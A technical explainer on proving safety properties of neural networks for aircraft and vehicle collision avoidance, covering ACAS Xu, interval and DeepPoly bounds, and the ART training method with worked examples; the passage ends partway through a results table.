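# Training neural networks to satisfy proven safety properties: aircraft and vehicle collision avoidance

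## Collision-avoidance networks and what can be proved about them

Correct-by-construction training is a way of training a neural network that, if it finishes successfully, also produces a proof that the network satisfies stated safety properties. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs fit a finite set of examples, and developers then test the network on further examples. This does not prove the properties, because a network that takes real numbers as inputs has infinitely many possible inputs, and developers cannot test them all. Researchers who want such proofs have repeatedly studied networks that recommend turns to an aircraft on course for a mid-air collision.

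Researchers have proved properties of collision-avoidance networks, but an aircraft that follows the advice of such a network can still collide. Understanding why requires knowing what the networks do and exactly what the proofs establish.

### ACAS Xu and its 45 networks

A collision avoidance system is the last layer of protection in the air, after airspace design and air traffic controllers' instructions. It is most active in the final minute before a predicted collision. The aircraft that carries it is called the ownship, and the other aircraft is the intruder. Airliners now carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which runs on hand-written rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor family, ACAS X, whose logic is a large table of numbers computed in advance by optimisation. For each state of an encounter,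 the table holds a score for every available manoeuvre, and the system picks the one with the best score. ACAS Xu is a version for unmanned aircraft. It can recommend climbs, descents and turns, but the neural networks cover only the turns.

The turn logic has seven inputs:

- the distance ρ from ownship to intruder, in feet;
- the angle θ at which the intruder lies, relative to the ownship's heading;
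- the intruder's heading ψ, relative to the ownship's heading;
- the ownship's speed v_own and the intruder's speed v_int, in feet per second;
- the time τ until the two aircraft lose vertical separation;
- the previous advisory.

The output is one of five advisories: clear of conflict (COC), which advises no turn; a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second; or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

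Researchers turned to neural networks because the table is too big. According to Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, the optimisation produces hundreds of gigabytes. Reducing the number of grid points by a factor of 180 still leaves 120 million, with five scores each, which take up more than 2 GB. Certifying new avionics hardware is slow and expensive, so the logic should run on old hardware, and they judged that anything under 120 MB would be small enough. They therefore trained a network to reproduce the scores. The scores of the best and second-best advisories often differ by very little, so a small error can swap them, and the training loss penalised errors more heavily in the direction that could cause a swap. This raised the share of the table's turning advisories that the network reproduced from 72 to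 74 per cent with ordinary squared error to 90 to 94 per cent. In simulated encounters the network did better than the table on most measures, but in some states its advice still differs from the table's.

To speed up the computation, the developers then replaced the single network with 45, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ between 0 and 100 seconds. Each network takes the five remaining inputs and returns five scores, the lowest of which marks the advisory to issue. It has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. Each of these neurons computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, then applies ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces a negative result with zero. The 45 networks together take up about 3 MB.

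The 45 ACAS Xu networks are research networks, so a fault in one of them is not a fault in any aircraft now flying. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the study that made them famous, calls them an early prototype. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) describes the ACAS Xu of the standards committee RTCA SC-147 as a controller that reads its advisories from lookup tables, and the 45 networks as an alternative design. The 2025 review still presents ACAS X as a table, and neural compression as a research idea that helped start the field of network verification.

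Two other problems involve road vehicles. One is a collision-detection benchmark, which *ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) uses alongside ACAS Xu. A network receives six numbers about two cars on curved paths and predicts whether they will collide. In the other problem, a cruise controller must keep its car from hitting the car ahead.

### Input–output properties

Nobody can write down the correct output for every input of such a network; if anyone could, there would be little need for the network. What engineers can write down are partial rules. An input–output property consists of a region R of inputs and a condition C on outputs, and a network F satisfies it when

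for every x in R, F(x) satisfies C.

In the form Lin and colleagues use, R is a box, with a lower and an upper bound for each input, and C combines linear inequalities between the output scores using "and", "or" and "not".

Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten such properties for ACAS Xu, and these have served as the benchmark ever since. In words, property 3 requires that the network not return "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close, straight ahead and coming towards the ownship. In symbols, whenever

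1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

the scores must satisfy

y_COC > min(y_WL, y_WR, y_SL, y_SR),

where W and S stand for weak and strong, and L and R for left and right. Angles are in radians, so ψ ≥ 3.10 means an almost exactly opposite heading. The lowest score wins, so the inequality keeps COC from winning.

If two aircraft meet head-on at the same height within property 3's region, a near mid-air collision happens whether or not the network satisfies the property. The ACAS Xu studies define this unsafe event as an approach to less than 500 feet horizontally with vertical separation lost. At the speeds the property covers, the aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet away they meet in less than a second. In that time a strong turn shifts the ownship sideways by less than 25 feet. The advisories that could have kept the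 aircraft apart came several seconds earlier, at distances outside the property's region. The property is still a fair test, since a network that returned "clear of conflict" here could hardly be trusted elsewhere.

### One decision and the closed loop

Property 3 concerns a single decision: one input, one output, and no question about what happens next. Engineers call this the open loop. In the closed loop the network and the moving aircraft form one system, and each decision changes the next input. Clavière and colleagues model it for ACAS Xu as follows. Once per second the controller reads the positions, headings and speeds, and selects one of five turn rates (0, ±1.5 or ±3 degrees per second) for the next second. Meanwhile a differential equation moves both aircraft continuously. The safety claim now has a different form:

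for every starting state and every later time t in the encounter, the distance at t is at least 500 feet.

Input–output properties of a network establish this claim only if someone also shows that the properties and the equations of motion together imply it. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) gives a simple example of such an argument, in which a car must stop within three seconds whenever the traffic light is red. One proof shows that the network classifies images of a red light as red. A second, about the brakes and vehicle, shows that the speed falls to zero within three seconds of the signal "red". Both proofs are needed to show that the car stops in time, and the conclusion holds only for images in the regions that the first proof covers.

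Guy Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the ACAS Xu networks' advisories avoids collisions, and in 2020 Clavière and colleagues wrote that a proof was still lacking. Later searches of the closed loop, in which the aircraft follow the networks' advisories, found collisions. Even a closed-loop proof would show safety only in a mathematical model of two aircraft, which is weaker than showing safety in use.

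### Proved, violated and unproved

The older way to prove a property is to train the network first and verify it afterwards. Reluplex, a program by Guy Katz and colleagues, searches for a counterexample, which is an input inside the region whose output breaks the condition. If the search shows that none exists, the property is proved.

The ReLUs make verification difficult. Once each neuron's sum is fixed as positive or negative, the network is a linear function, and the simplex algorithm, a standard method, can check the property. But 300 neurons allow up to 2^300 combinations, and the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Reluplex lets the search temporarily violate some ReLU equations and repairs them as it goes. It splits into the two cases only for neurons whose equations are hard to repair, and often only about a tenth of the neurons needed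 splitting. Even so, checking property 6 on a single network took about 50 hours.

Abstraction is cheaper. Instead of following single inputs, the analysis pushes a whole set of values through the network in a simplified form that may grow too large but never loses a possible output. Such a form is an abstract domain, and the simplest one uses intervals. Lin and colleagues offer a toy network small enough to check by hand. From a car's radar it receives an object's approach speed v and direction θ, and it returns a score y1 for reporting the object and y2 for ignoring it:

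q1 = max(0, v + 0.5θ), q2 = max(0, v − θ),
y1 = q1 − q2, y2 = 0.5q1 + q2.

The network should always report objects in front of the car that are stationary or approaching, so the property to prove is that y1 > y2 for all v between 0 and 5 and all θ between 0.5 and 2.5. Interval arithmetic bounds q1 between 0.25 and 6.25 and q2 between 0 and 4.5, which puts y1 between −4.25 and 6.25 and y2 between 0.125 and 7.625. The proof fails because the ranges for y1 and y2 overlap.

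An interval proof can fail whether the property is true or false. Here the property is false, since v = 4 and θ = 1 give y1 = 1.5 and y2 = 5.25, a genuine counterexample. In the smaller region where v is between 0 and 1 and θ is between 1 and 2.5, v never exceeds θ, so q2 is zero, y1 is exactly twice y2, and the property holds for every input. The proof still fails there because the intervals, 0.5 to 2.25 for y1 and 0.25 to 1.125 for y2, overlap. They allow y1 = 0.5 together with y2 = 1.125, a pair that would need two different values of q1 at once. This pair is a spurious counterexample, meaning one that exists only in the abstraction. Refinement, which splits the region into smaller ones, removes it. The proof succeeds once the largest q1 in each piece is less than twice the smallest.

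So a property is violated when a concrete input breaks it, and unproved when the analysis has found neither a proof nor such an input. In the standard terms, given by Clavière and colleagues, a sound analysis classifies a network as correct only if it is correct, and a complete one classifies a network as incorrect only if it is incorrect. Interval analysis is sound but not complete. Reluplex is both in theory, but its implementation uses rounded computer arithmetic and so loses the strict guarantee. Abstraction can also simplify the network instead of the inputs. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* replaces the original network with a smaller one, built so that any property proved of the smaller network also holds for the original. Spurious counterexamples again require refinement.

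### The violations that started the work

The table lists the ten properties and the results Guy Katz and colleagues obtained for them in 2017. "Best" means the lowest score and "worst" means the highest.

| Property | Situation | Required output | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | COC score at most 1500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unproved (time-out) |
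| 2 | As in 1, after a turn advisory | COC not worst | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead, approaching | COC not best | 42 | all proved |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship | COC not best | 42 | all proved |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right best | 1 | proved |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | COC best | 1 | proved |
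| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | unproved (time-out) |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, after "weak left" | COC or weak left best | 1 | violated |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, after "weak right" | Strong left best | 1 | proved |
| 10 | Intruder far away | COC best | 1 | proved |

Lin and colleagues started from these results, writing that 36 of the 45 networks are reported to violate safety properties and 9 are reported safe. The figure of 36 equals the 35 violations of property 2 plus the one of property 8, so it counts 36 different networks only if the network that broke property 8 is the one that satisfied property 2. A network breaks property 2 by ranking "clear of conflict" last when the intruder is far away and slow, which would probably lead to a needless turn. Guy Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks have a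 strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. The violation of property 8 was a real discrepancy with the lookup table, which simulations had also shown and the developers meant to remove by retraining. The networks counted as unsafe therefore broke a written rule, in nearly every case one about unnecessary alerts.

The same properties still serve as a test for verification programs. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, count 186 instances, each pairing one network with one property, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. This exceeds the 171 pairs of 2017 because the competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, including those that the original definitions left out. A violation on one of those added pairs need not breach anything the first study required. A correct proof or a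 correct counterexample earns 10 points, a time-out or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a seventh edition followed in Lisbon in 2026, again with common file formats and hardware.

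Faster verification does not repair a network, though. A counterexample identifies one bad input, but not which of some 13,000 weights to change or how to change them without creating a new violation elsewhere. Lin and colleagues criticize verification after training for this reason, and their method, ART, builds the property into training.

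## Training on whole regions of inputs instead of single examples

Ordinary training computes a loss, a number that grows with the network's errors on the training examples, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Abstraction refinement-guided training (ART) adds a correctness loss, which grows with the worst violation that might occur anywhere in the property's input region. A correctness loss of zero proves the property. To compute this loss, ART measures how far a single output is from satisfying the condition, then bounds that distance for every output the region can produce.

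### The distance of one output from the condition

Let y be the list of scores that the network returns for one input, and C the condition that the property places on them. Lin and colleagues define the distance from y to C as

dist(y, C) = the smallest g(y, q) among all q that satisfy C,

where g is an ordinary distance, such as the Euclidean one. An output that satisfies C has distance zero. For a single linear inequality a·y ≤ b, the Euclidean distance is max(0, (a·y − b)/‖a‖), where ‖a‖ is the length of the vector a. For the toy radar network, where reporting must outscore ignoring (y1 > y2), this gives

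dist(y, C) = max(0, (y2 − y1)/√2).

The counterexample v = 4, θ = 1 has y1 = 1.5 and y2 = 5.25, so its distance is 3.75/√2, or about 2.65.

Most conditions combine several inequalities, and two rules cover them:

dist(y, A and B) = max(dist(y, A), dist(y, B)),
dist(y, A or B) = min(dist(y, A), dist(y, B)).

ACAS Xu needs both. Property 10 requires "clear of conflict" to score lower than all four turns, which are weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Suppose it scores 13 and the turns, in that order, score 12, 15, 10 and 14. Its score is 1 higher than weak left's and 3 higher than strong left's. The larger gap determines the distance, which is 3/√2. Property 3 requires the opposite, that at least one turn score lower than "clear of conflict". Suppose "clear of conflict" now scores 10 and the turns score 12, 15, 11 and 14. Strong left has the lowest score of the turns, 1 higher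 than "clear of conflict", so the distance is 1/√2.

The "and" rule, which takes the maximum of two distances, does not always give the true distance. From the point (1, 1), the nearest point with y1 ≤ 0 and y2 ≤ 0 is the origin, √2 away, but the rule gives 1. Lin and colleagues accept the error because the rule is easy to compute and gives zero only if both distances are zero. Similarly, the minimum, used for "or", is zero only if at least one distance is zero.

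However, a distance of zero proves only that y1 ≥ y2, not that y1 > y2. If both equal 3, for example, the formula gives zero even though y1 > y2 is false. The theorem in the ART paper also covers strict inequalities, so it is slightly too strong as written. Requiring y1 to exceed y2 by at least a small margin fixes this. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) train networks with a similar loss and add such a margin where their condition is strict.

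### The worst distance over a region

The next step is to push the whole region through the network in an abstract domain. For intervals the rule fits in two lines. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each box by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width in each dimension. A layer with weights W and constants b turns them into

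new centre = Wμ + b, new radius = |W| r,

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU simply acts on both ends of each interval. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the radar example v runs from 0 to 5 and θ from 0.5 to 2.5, so the centre is (2.5, 1.5) and the radius (2.5, 1). Before the ReLU, the first layer computes

p1 = v + 0.5θ, with centre 3.25 and radius 3, so between 0.25 and 6.25;
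p2 = v − θ, with centre 1 and radius 3.5, so between −2.5 and 4.5.

The ReLU passes p1 through unchanged as q1 and sets the negative values of p2 to zero to give q2. The output layer computes y1 = q1 − q2 and y2 = 0.5q1 + q2, which gives the ranges from the failed proof, with y1 between −4.25 and 6.25 and y2 between 0.125 and 7.625.

Write Y for this set of possible outputs. The correctness loss of the network F on the region R is the worst distance in it:

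L(F, R) = the largest dist(y, C) among all y in Y.

The worst pair in the example combines the lowest y1 with the highest y2. Their difference is 7.625 + 4.25 = 11.875, and the loss is 11.875/√2, or about 8.4.

Zero loss implies the property. Let x be any input in R. The abstract domain is sound, so the set computed after each layer contains that layer's output for x, and the final set Y contains F(x). Distances are never negative, so if the largest distance in Y is zero, F(x) has distance zero and satisfies C (with a margin, if C is strict). Since x was arbitrary, the property holds on all of R. The argument relies only on the soundness of intervals, so any other sound domain can replace them.

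A positive loss on its own neither proves the property nor shows a violation, because it may come from outputs in Y that the network never produces.

A positive correctness loss is still useful because standard software can calculate how it would respond to a small change in each weight. This is possible because every operation in the loss (adding, multiplying, taking a maximum or a minimum) is differentiable except at isolated kinks. The result gives the direction to move each weight to shrink the worst case over the entire region, which a single counterexample does not provide.

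### How much of the loss is real

In an example this small, the true worst case is easy to find. The quantity that matters is

y2 − y1 = 2q2 − 0.5q1.

If v is below θ, q2 is zero and the difference is negative, as it should be. Otherwise, the difference is 1.5v − 2.25θ. Its maximum is 7.5 − 1.125 = 6.375, at v = 5 and θ = 0.5, which represents a fast object near the edge of the frontal region. The true worst distance is therefore 6.375/√2, while the interval loss is 11.875/√2, so nearly half of the loss (5.5/√2) is spurious.

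The violation is real. The untrained network fails to respond to the object whenever v exceeds 1.5θ, which happens in 55 per cent of the region.

The excess arises because interval arithmetic does not track which inputs produce each end point. The highest calculated y2 combines q1 = 6.25, which occurs only at θ = 2.5, with q2 = 4.5, which occurs only at θ = 0.5. The lowest calculated y1 combines q1 = 0.25, which requires v = 0, with q2 = 4.5, which requires v = 5. No input can produce either of these bounds.

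An inflated loss can do harm by distorting the direction in which training changes the weights. For example, raising the weight of q1 in y1, currently 1, raises the score for reporting. At the true worst input q1 is 5.25, so raising this weight by a small amount δ narrows the gap between y2 and y1 by 5.25δ. The interval calculation pairs the lowest y1 with q1 = 0.25, so there the same change seems to narrow the gap by only 0.25δ. Gradient descent on the interval loss will therefore leave this weight almost unchanged and change the other three output weights, even though raising it is tied with lowering the weight of q1 in y2 as the most effective of the simple repairs. Lin and colleagues note more generally that a loose abstraction reduces both the chance of a proof and the accuracy of the network, and they split the region to address this.

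### Splitting the region

Halving the ranges of v and θ gives four boxes, each with its own interval loss. The table gives the interval loss and the true worst distance, both multiplied by √2 for readability.

| v | θ | Interval loss × √2 | True worst distance × √2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 5.375 | 2.625 |
| 0 to 2.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 3.125 | 0.375 |
| 2.5 to 5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 9.125 | 6.375 |
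| 2.5 to 5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 6.875 | 4.125 |

If a real input had produced the original loss of 11.875, it would lie in one of the four boxes, and that box would have a loss of at least 11.875. All four boxes have smaller losses, so no real input produces the original figure. This check doesn't require computing the true worst case.

The two columns differ by 2.75 in every row, half of the original 5.5. For all these boxes, the spurious part equals the width of the v range plus a quarter of the width of the θ range, so halving both widths halves the error. Splitting does not remove the true violations, and all four boxes contain some, so no amount of splitting will prove the property unless the network's weights change.

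ART therefore alternates between changing the weights and splitting the boxes. It keeps a list of boxes, which at first holds only the property's region (or several regions, if there are several properties), and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the correctness loss of every box on the list and add the losses up. Compute the accuracy loss on the labelled training examples.
2. If the summed correctness loss is zero and the accuracy loss is below a chosen bound, stop and return the network.
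3. Otherwise, take one gradient step on the sum of the correctness loss and the accuracy loss.
4. Pick the k boxes with the largest correctness losses. For each, score every input dimension by the slope of the loss in that dimension times the width of the box, and cut the box in half along the dimension with the highest score.
5. Put the halves on the list in place of the boxes they came from, and return to step 1.

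In the radar example, with a learning rate of 0.01, the largest loss on the list fell to zero after 11 iterations. By then, training had split the single region into 76 boxes. This proved that the trained network never ignores a stationary or approaching object in front of the car, for any combination of speed and angle in the region.

Steps 1 to 3 include an accuracy loss because a network can easily satisfy its property without being useful. For example, the radar network satisfies its property if y1 = q1 and y2 = 0, since q1 is at least 0.25 throughout the region. Outside the region, however, both scores are zero for most receding objects, so they don't determine whether to report or ignore the object. Input–output properties constrain the network only inside their regions, and often only loosely there, so the network has to learn the rest of its useful behaviour from the labelled examples.

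The score in step 4 estimates how much the loss varies across the box in each dimension. In the first split of the example, the loss rises by 2.5 (before division by √2) for each unit that the upper end of the v range moves up or the lower end of the θ range moves down. Since the slopes are equal, v scores higher because its range is wider, at 5 against 2 for θ. Halving the v range lowers the largest loss from 11.875/√2 to 9.375/√2, while halving the θ range would lower it only to 11.625/√2. Verification programs use much the same score for trained networks. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain that this leading verification program can cut the longest side of a box, but that in practice they often prefer to multiply each side by the slope of a linear bound and cut where the product is largest. Neither method guarantees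 the best cut.

Splitting a region also increases the influence of the correctness loss on training relative to the accuracy loss, because the gradient step uses the sum of the losses over all the pieces. The losses of the four boxes in the table sum to 24.5/√2, about twice the undivided region's 11.875/√2, although each box's loss is smaller. The correctness loss can therefore rise during training without the network getting worse. Lin and colleagues note that users may give the properties different positive weights without affecting soundness, which is one way to restore the balance.

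### Why the proof survives the splitting

Cutting a box leaves two halves that together cover it completely, so every input in the original region lies in at least one box on the list, however many cuts the program makes. Losses are never negative, so if they sum to zero, each box has loss zero. By the earlier proof, the property then holds on each box, and therefore on the whole region.

Step 1 recomputes the loss of every box with the current weights, because a gradient step made to reduce the loss of one box can raise the loss of another from zero to a positive value. The program returns the network only if all the losses are zero in the same iteration, so the proof doesn't depend on earlier results. The sequence of cuts and gradient steps affects how long training takes, but not whether the proof is valid.

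Likewise, poor scores or a poor choice of k waste time, but they cannot produce a false proof. This is a practical advantage, because the heuristics can be crude as long as the bounds are sound.

Many verification programs are built on splitting regions until the bounds are tight enough, an idea older than ART. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines this procedure, known as branch-and-bound, for a fixed network. The program keeps a list of subproblems, computes bounds for each, splits those that remain open, and stops when the list is empty or it finds a counterexample. Some programs also split on the state of individual neurons, treating a ReLU as on in one subproblem and off in the other, but ART splits only the inputs. The main difference is that when a box contains a real violation, ART changes the network and continues, whereas branch-and-bound stops and reports "violated".

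### The number of boxes

Halving a box along every input dimension produces 2^d smaller boxes for a network with d inputs. That is 4 boxes for two inputs and 32 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network. Each further round of halving multiplies the number of boxes by 2^d.

In the radar example, the spurious part of the loss starts at 5.5/√2 and halves with each round. Bringing it below 0.1/√2 everywhere takes six rounds and 4^6 = 4,096 boxes. A network with five inputs and a similar error would need 32^6 boxes, more than a billion. The number of boxes matters most when the network satisfies a property only narrowly, because the proof succeeds only if the error in the bounds is smaller than the margin by which the property holds.

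ART avoids much of this work by splitting only the boxes with the largest losses, and only along one side at a time. Large parts of a region may not need to be split. The example used only 76 boxes, partly because training was also moving the network away from the boundary of its property.

Selective splitting slows the growth but does not stop it. Kong and colleagues give the clearest recent measurements, from a related problem. They train a network to act as a certificate for a randomly disturbed system. A certificate is a function that satisfies certain inequalities everywhere in a region. These inequalities guarantee that the system has at least a given probability, here 95 per cent, of reaching its goal before it enters an unsafe state. Their loss, like ART's, adds up bounds on the worst violation in each box, so a loss of zero proves the inequalities. They also split only the worst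 boxes and, unlike ART, merge neighbouring boxes that satisfy the inequalities comfortably. The average results for one family of test systems of adjustable size were as follows.

| Dimensions | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

Beyond five dimensions, Kong and colleagues used random samples instead of boxes. This method handled ten dimensions in seconds or minutes, but its guarantee is weaker. It shows with very high confidence that the inequalities hold on all but a small part of the region, and that part may contain violations.

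Collision-avoidance networks are well suited to training by boxes because they have only five or six inputs. A camera image has thousands, and halving the range of every pixel even once would produce too many boxes to train on.

### Why the training may never finish

The loop can exit only in step 2, and it is not guaranteed to do so. Lin and colleagues prove that any network ART returns satisfies its properties, but they do not prove that ART will return one.

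Training can fail for several reasons. It may be impossible for a network of the chosen size to satisfy both the property and the accuracy bound. If some training labels violate the property, reducing one loss can increase the other, and a strict accuracy bound may be unattainable. Even if a suitable network exists, gradient descent may settle in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the loss. This happened on the collision-detection benchmark, where ART stopped with 481 of 500 properties proved. The list of boxes may also outgrow the computer's memory before the bounds are tight enough.

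Kong and colleagues prove that if a network satisfies all the inequalities strictly, its loss tends to zero as the boxes shrink towards points, provided that the bounds become exact as the boxes shrink. Enough splitting therefore produces a proof for any network that satisfies the inequalities with some margin. If the network meets its condition with exact equality at some input, the bounds may still slightly violate the condition however small the boxes become. The theorem assumes a network that already satisfies the inequalities and does not guarantee that training will find one.

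In practice, every program of this kind has a limit on how long it runs. The ACAS Xu runs lasted at most 100 epochs, each one pass through the loop. When Kong and colleagues' algorithm reaches its limit, it returns "UNSAT". Here that means only that the compute ran out, although logicians use the word for a proof that no solution exists. The property is unproved for the last network in the run, and a longer run or a different starting point might have succeeded. Li and colleagues use a better word, "inconclusive", for the same situation in verification.

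### Tighter bounds with DeepPoly

Smaller boxes and tighter bounds both reduce spurious losses. Lin and colleagues use intervals only for the radar example. All their benchmark experiments use DeepPoly, the abstract domain that Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*.

DeepPoly stores an interval for each neuron, plus two linear formulas, one that bounds the neuron's value from below and one from above in terms of earlier neurons. A weighted sum is already linear, so its formulas are exact. For a ReLU with input p between l and u, there are three cases. If u is at most zero, the output is zero. If l is at least zero, the output is p. Both of these are exact as well. If zero lies strictly between l and u, the output q bends at zero and no single line can follow it, so DeepPoly encloses it between lines:

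q ≤ u(p − l)/(u − l), and either q ≥ 0 or q ≥ p.

The upper line joins the two end points of the bent curve. For the lower line, DeepPoly uses q ≥ 0 if u ≤ −l and q ≥ p otherwise, because that choice encloses the smaller area. Using both lower lines would be tighter, but the number of combinations could then double with every neuron that enters a sum, so Singh and colleagues keep only one.

DeepPoly bounds a neuron by writing it in terms of the previous layer's neurons, replacing those neurons with their own formulas, and repeating this back to the inputs. It then inserts the input ranges. Interval methods lack this back-substitution, which lets effects cancel in the formula before any range is inserted, as can happen when an input pushes one neuron up and another down.

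The same applies at the output. In an example from Singh and colleagues, one output lies between 1 and 5.5 and the other between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which output is larger. DeepPoly treats the difference between the outputs as one more neuron and substitutes back. It finds that the difference lies between 1 and 4, so the first output is always larger. Gowal and colleagues use a similar method with plain intervals, merging the network's last layer with the condition to be proven.

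Applied to the radar network before training, the four possibilities give the following upper bounds on y2 − y1, whose true maximum is 6.375.

| Method | Bound on y2 − y1 | Spurious part |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, outputs bounded separately | 11.875 | 5.5 |
| Intervals, difference bounded as one expression | 8.875 | 2.5 |
| DeepPoly, outputs bounded separately | 8.16 | 1.79 |
| DeepPoly, difference bounded as one expression | 6.375 | 0 |

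The last row takes only a few lines to check. Since p1 is always positive, q1 is exactly v + 0.5θ. Since p2 lies between −2.5 and 4.5, the upper line for q2 is (9/14)(v − θ + 2.5). Inserting both into 2q2 − 0.5q1 gives, with rounded coefficients,

y2 − y1 ≤ 0.786v − 1.536θ + 3.214,

which is largest at v = 5 and θ = 0.5, where it equals 6.375.

DeepPoly is exact here partly by luck, because the worst input happens to lie at one of the two end points where the upper line touches the ReLU. Between those points the line is above the ReLU, so DeepPoly can fail to prove a true property. For example, when v is between 0 and 2 and θ is between 1.4 and 2.5, the untrained network satisfies its property, since y2 − y1 is never above −0.15. But DeepPoly's upper bound on the difference is +0.08, so it cannot prove the property. Splitting the v range at 1 lets DeepPoly prove it in both halves. In the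 lower half, p2 is always negative, so q2 is exactly zero and the bound is −0.35. In the upper half, the line fits more closely and the bound is −0.15. The split works because it fixes one ReLU and narrows the input range of the other. Li and colleagues give the same two reasons why splitting works with linear bounds in general.

The tighter domain takes more computing time. For one neuron, the work of back-substitution grows with the number of layers times the square of the layer width, while an interval needs only one weighted sum. This is manageable for ACAS Xu, with six layers of 50 neurons. DeepPoly's formulas are also simple to differentiate, and neurons in the same layer do not depend on each other, so a graphics processor can handle them in parallel. Singh and colleagues pointed out that this made the domain suitable for training, and ART uses it for that purpose.

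### Earlier training on abstract domains

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) trained networks on sets before ART did, in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, known as DiffAI. Abstract interpretation is a general theory from program analysis for calculating with sets that may be larger than the exact ones. DiffAI made these calculations differentiable in several domains that trade speed against precision, and used them to train large networks. Later that year, Gowal and colleagues showed that intervals, the crudest domain, could do better than more refined ones if the training was set up carefully.

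Both works aimed at robustness, a more local property than those of ACAS Xu: a network that classifies an image correctly should still do so after any change of at most ε to each pixel. Each image therefore has its own region, a small cube around it. Gowal and colleagues use intervals to compute a lower bound on the correct label's score in the cube and an upper bound on every other label's score. They then train on a weighted sum of the usual loss on the image and the same loss on these worst-case scores. Training on the full cube from the start is unstable, so they begin with ε = 0 and ordinary training, and slowly increase both ε and the weight of the worst-case loss.

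The results were surprising because intervals are loose on ordinary networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.3 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the verified error fell from the previous best of 19.32 per cent to 8.05 per cent. The verified error is the share of test images for which the network is wrong or no proof of robustness succeeds. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it fell from 78.22 to 67.96 per cent at ε = 8/255, which is still high. Gowal and colleagues' explanation is that gradient descent on the interval loss favours weights for which intervals are accurate, so a bound that is loose for an arbitrary network can become tight for the one being trained.

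Gowal and colleagues' method gives a different kind of guarantee from ART's. Their training loss is a cross-entropy, which approaches zero but never reaches it, so completing training does not by itself prove anything. They verify each test image afterwards with an exact solver and report the proportion that pass. An image outside the test set has no proof until someone runs the solver on it. ART fixes the region in advance and requires a loss of exactly zero on all of it. A verified error of 8 per cent is a success in image classification, but a collision-avoidance network that satisfies property 3 on only 92 per cent of its region violates the property.

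Interval training remains the standard approach to robustness. According to *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), it underlies most certified training, meaning training that aims at provable bounds. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) relies on an open-source library devoted to such methods. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* cites a proof that networks that intervals can certify can approximate any continuous function, so in principle the restriction does not reduce expressive power. But it also cites a proof that the robustness intervals can certify has fundamental limits, and evidence that tighter bounds do not necessarily give better certified training.

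If networks adapt to loose bounds, as that last finding suggests, ART may gain little from using a tighter domain such as DeepPoly. Lin and colleagues reply that the earlier work did not deal with properties over large regions, where the error of the abstraction is no longer negligible. The radar example supports them, since the interval error there grows in proportion to the width of the box, and a region that spans half the possible speeds is much wider than a cube of 8/255 around a pixel. But adaptation helps on large regions too, since ART with its splitting switched off still produced proofs for most of the ACAS Xu networks. All the benchmark experiments use DeepPoly, so they don't show whether plain intervals would have done as well if the time saved on each box had been used to process more boxes.

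## How many safety properties the trained networks satisfy

ART produced a proof for all 45 ACAS Xu networks on which Lin and colleagues tried it. On the road-vehicle benchmark, it proved 481 of 500 properties and then stopped improving. The value of these results depends on how the experiments measured accuracy and how much of the input space the properties cover.

### ACAS Xu

The training data for the original ACAS Xu networks are not public, so Lin and colleagues drew 10,000 training points and 5,000 test points uniformly from the state space and labelled them with those networks' advisories. They started training from the original weights where available and from random weights otherwise. Before the first weight update, ART split the property regions into as many as 5,000 boxes. It then ran for up to 100 epochs, splitting up to 200 of the worst boxes in each epoch.

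Each network had to satisfy every property that applied to it. Lin and colleagues trained the 36 networks with reported violations and the nine reported to be safe, then repeated both experiments without splitting.

| Networks | Splitting | Proved | Lowest accuracy | Mean accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 reported unsafe | Yes | 100% | 90.38% | 96.10% | 98.70% |
| 36 reported unsafe | No | 94.44% | 87.88% | 94.45% | 98.22% |
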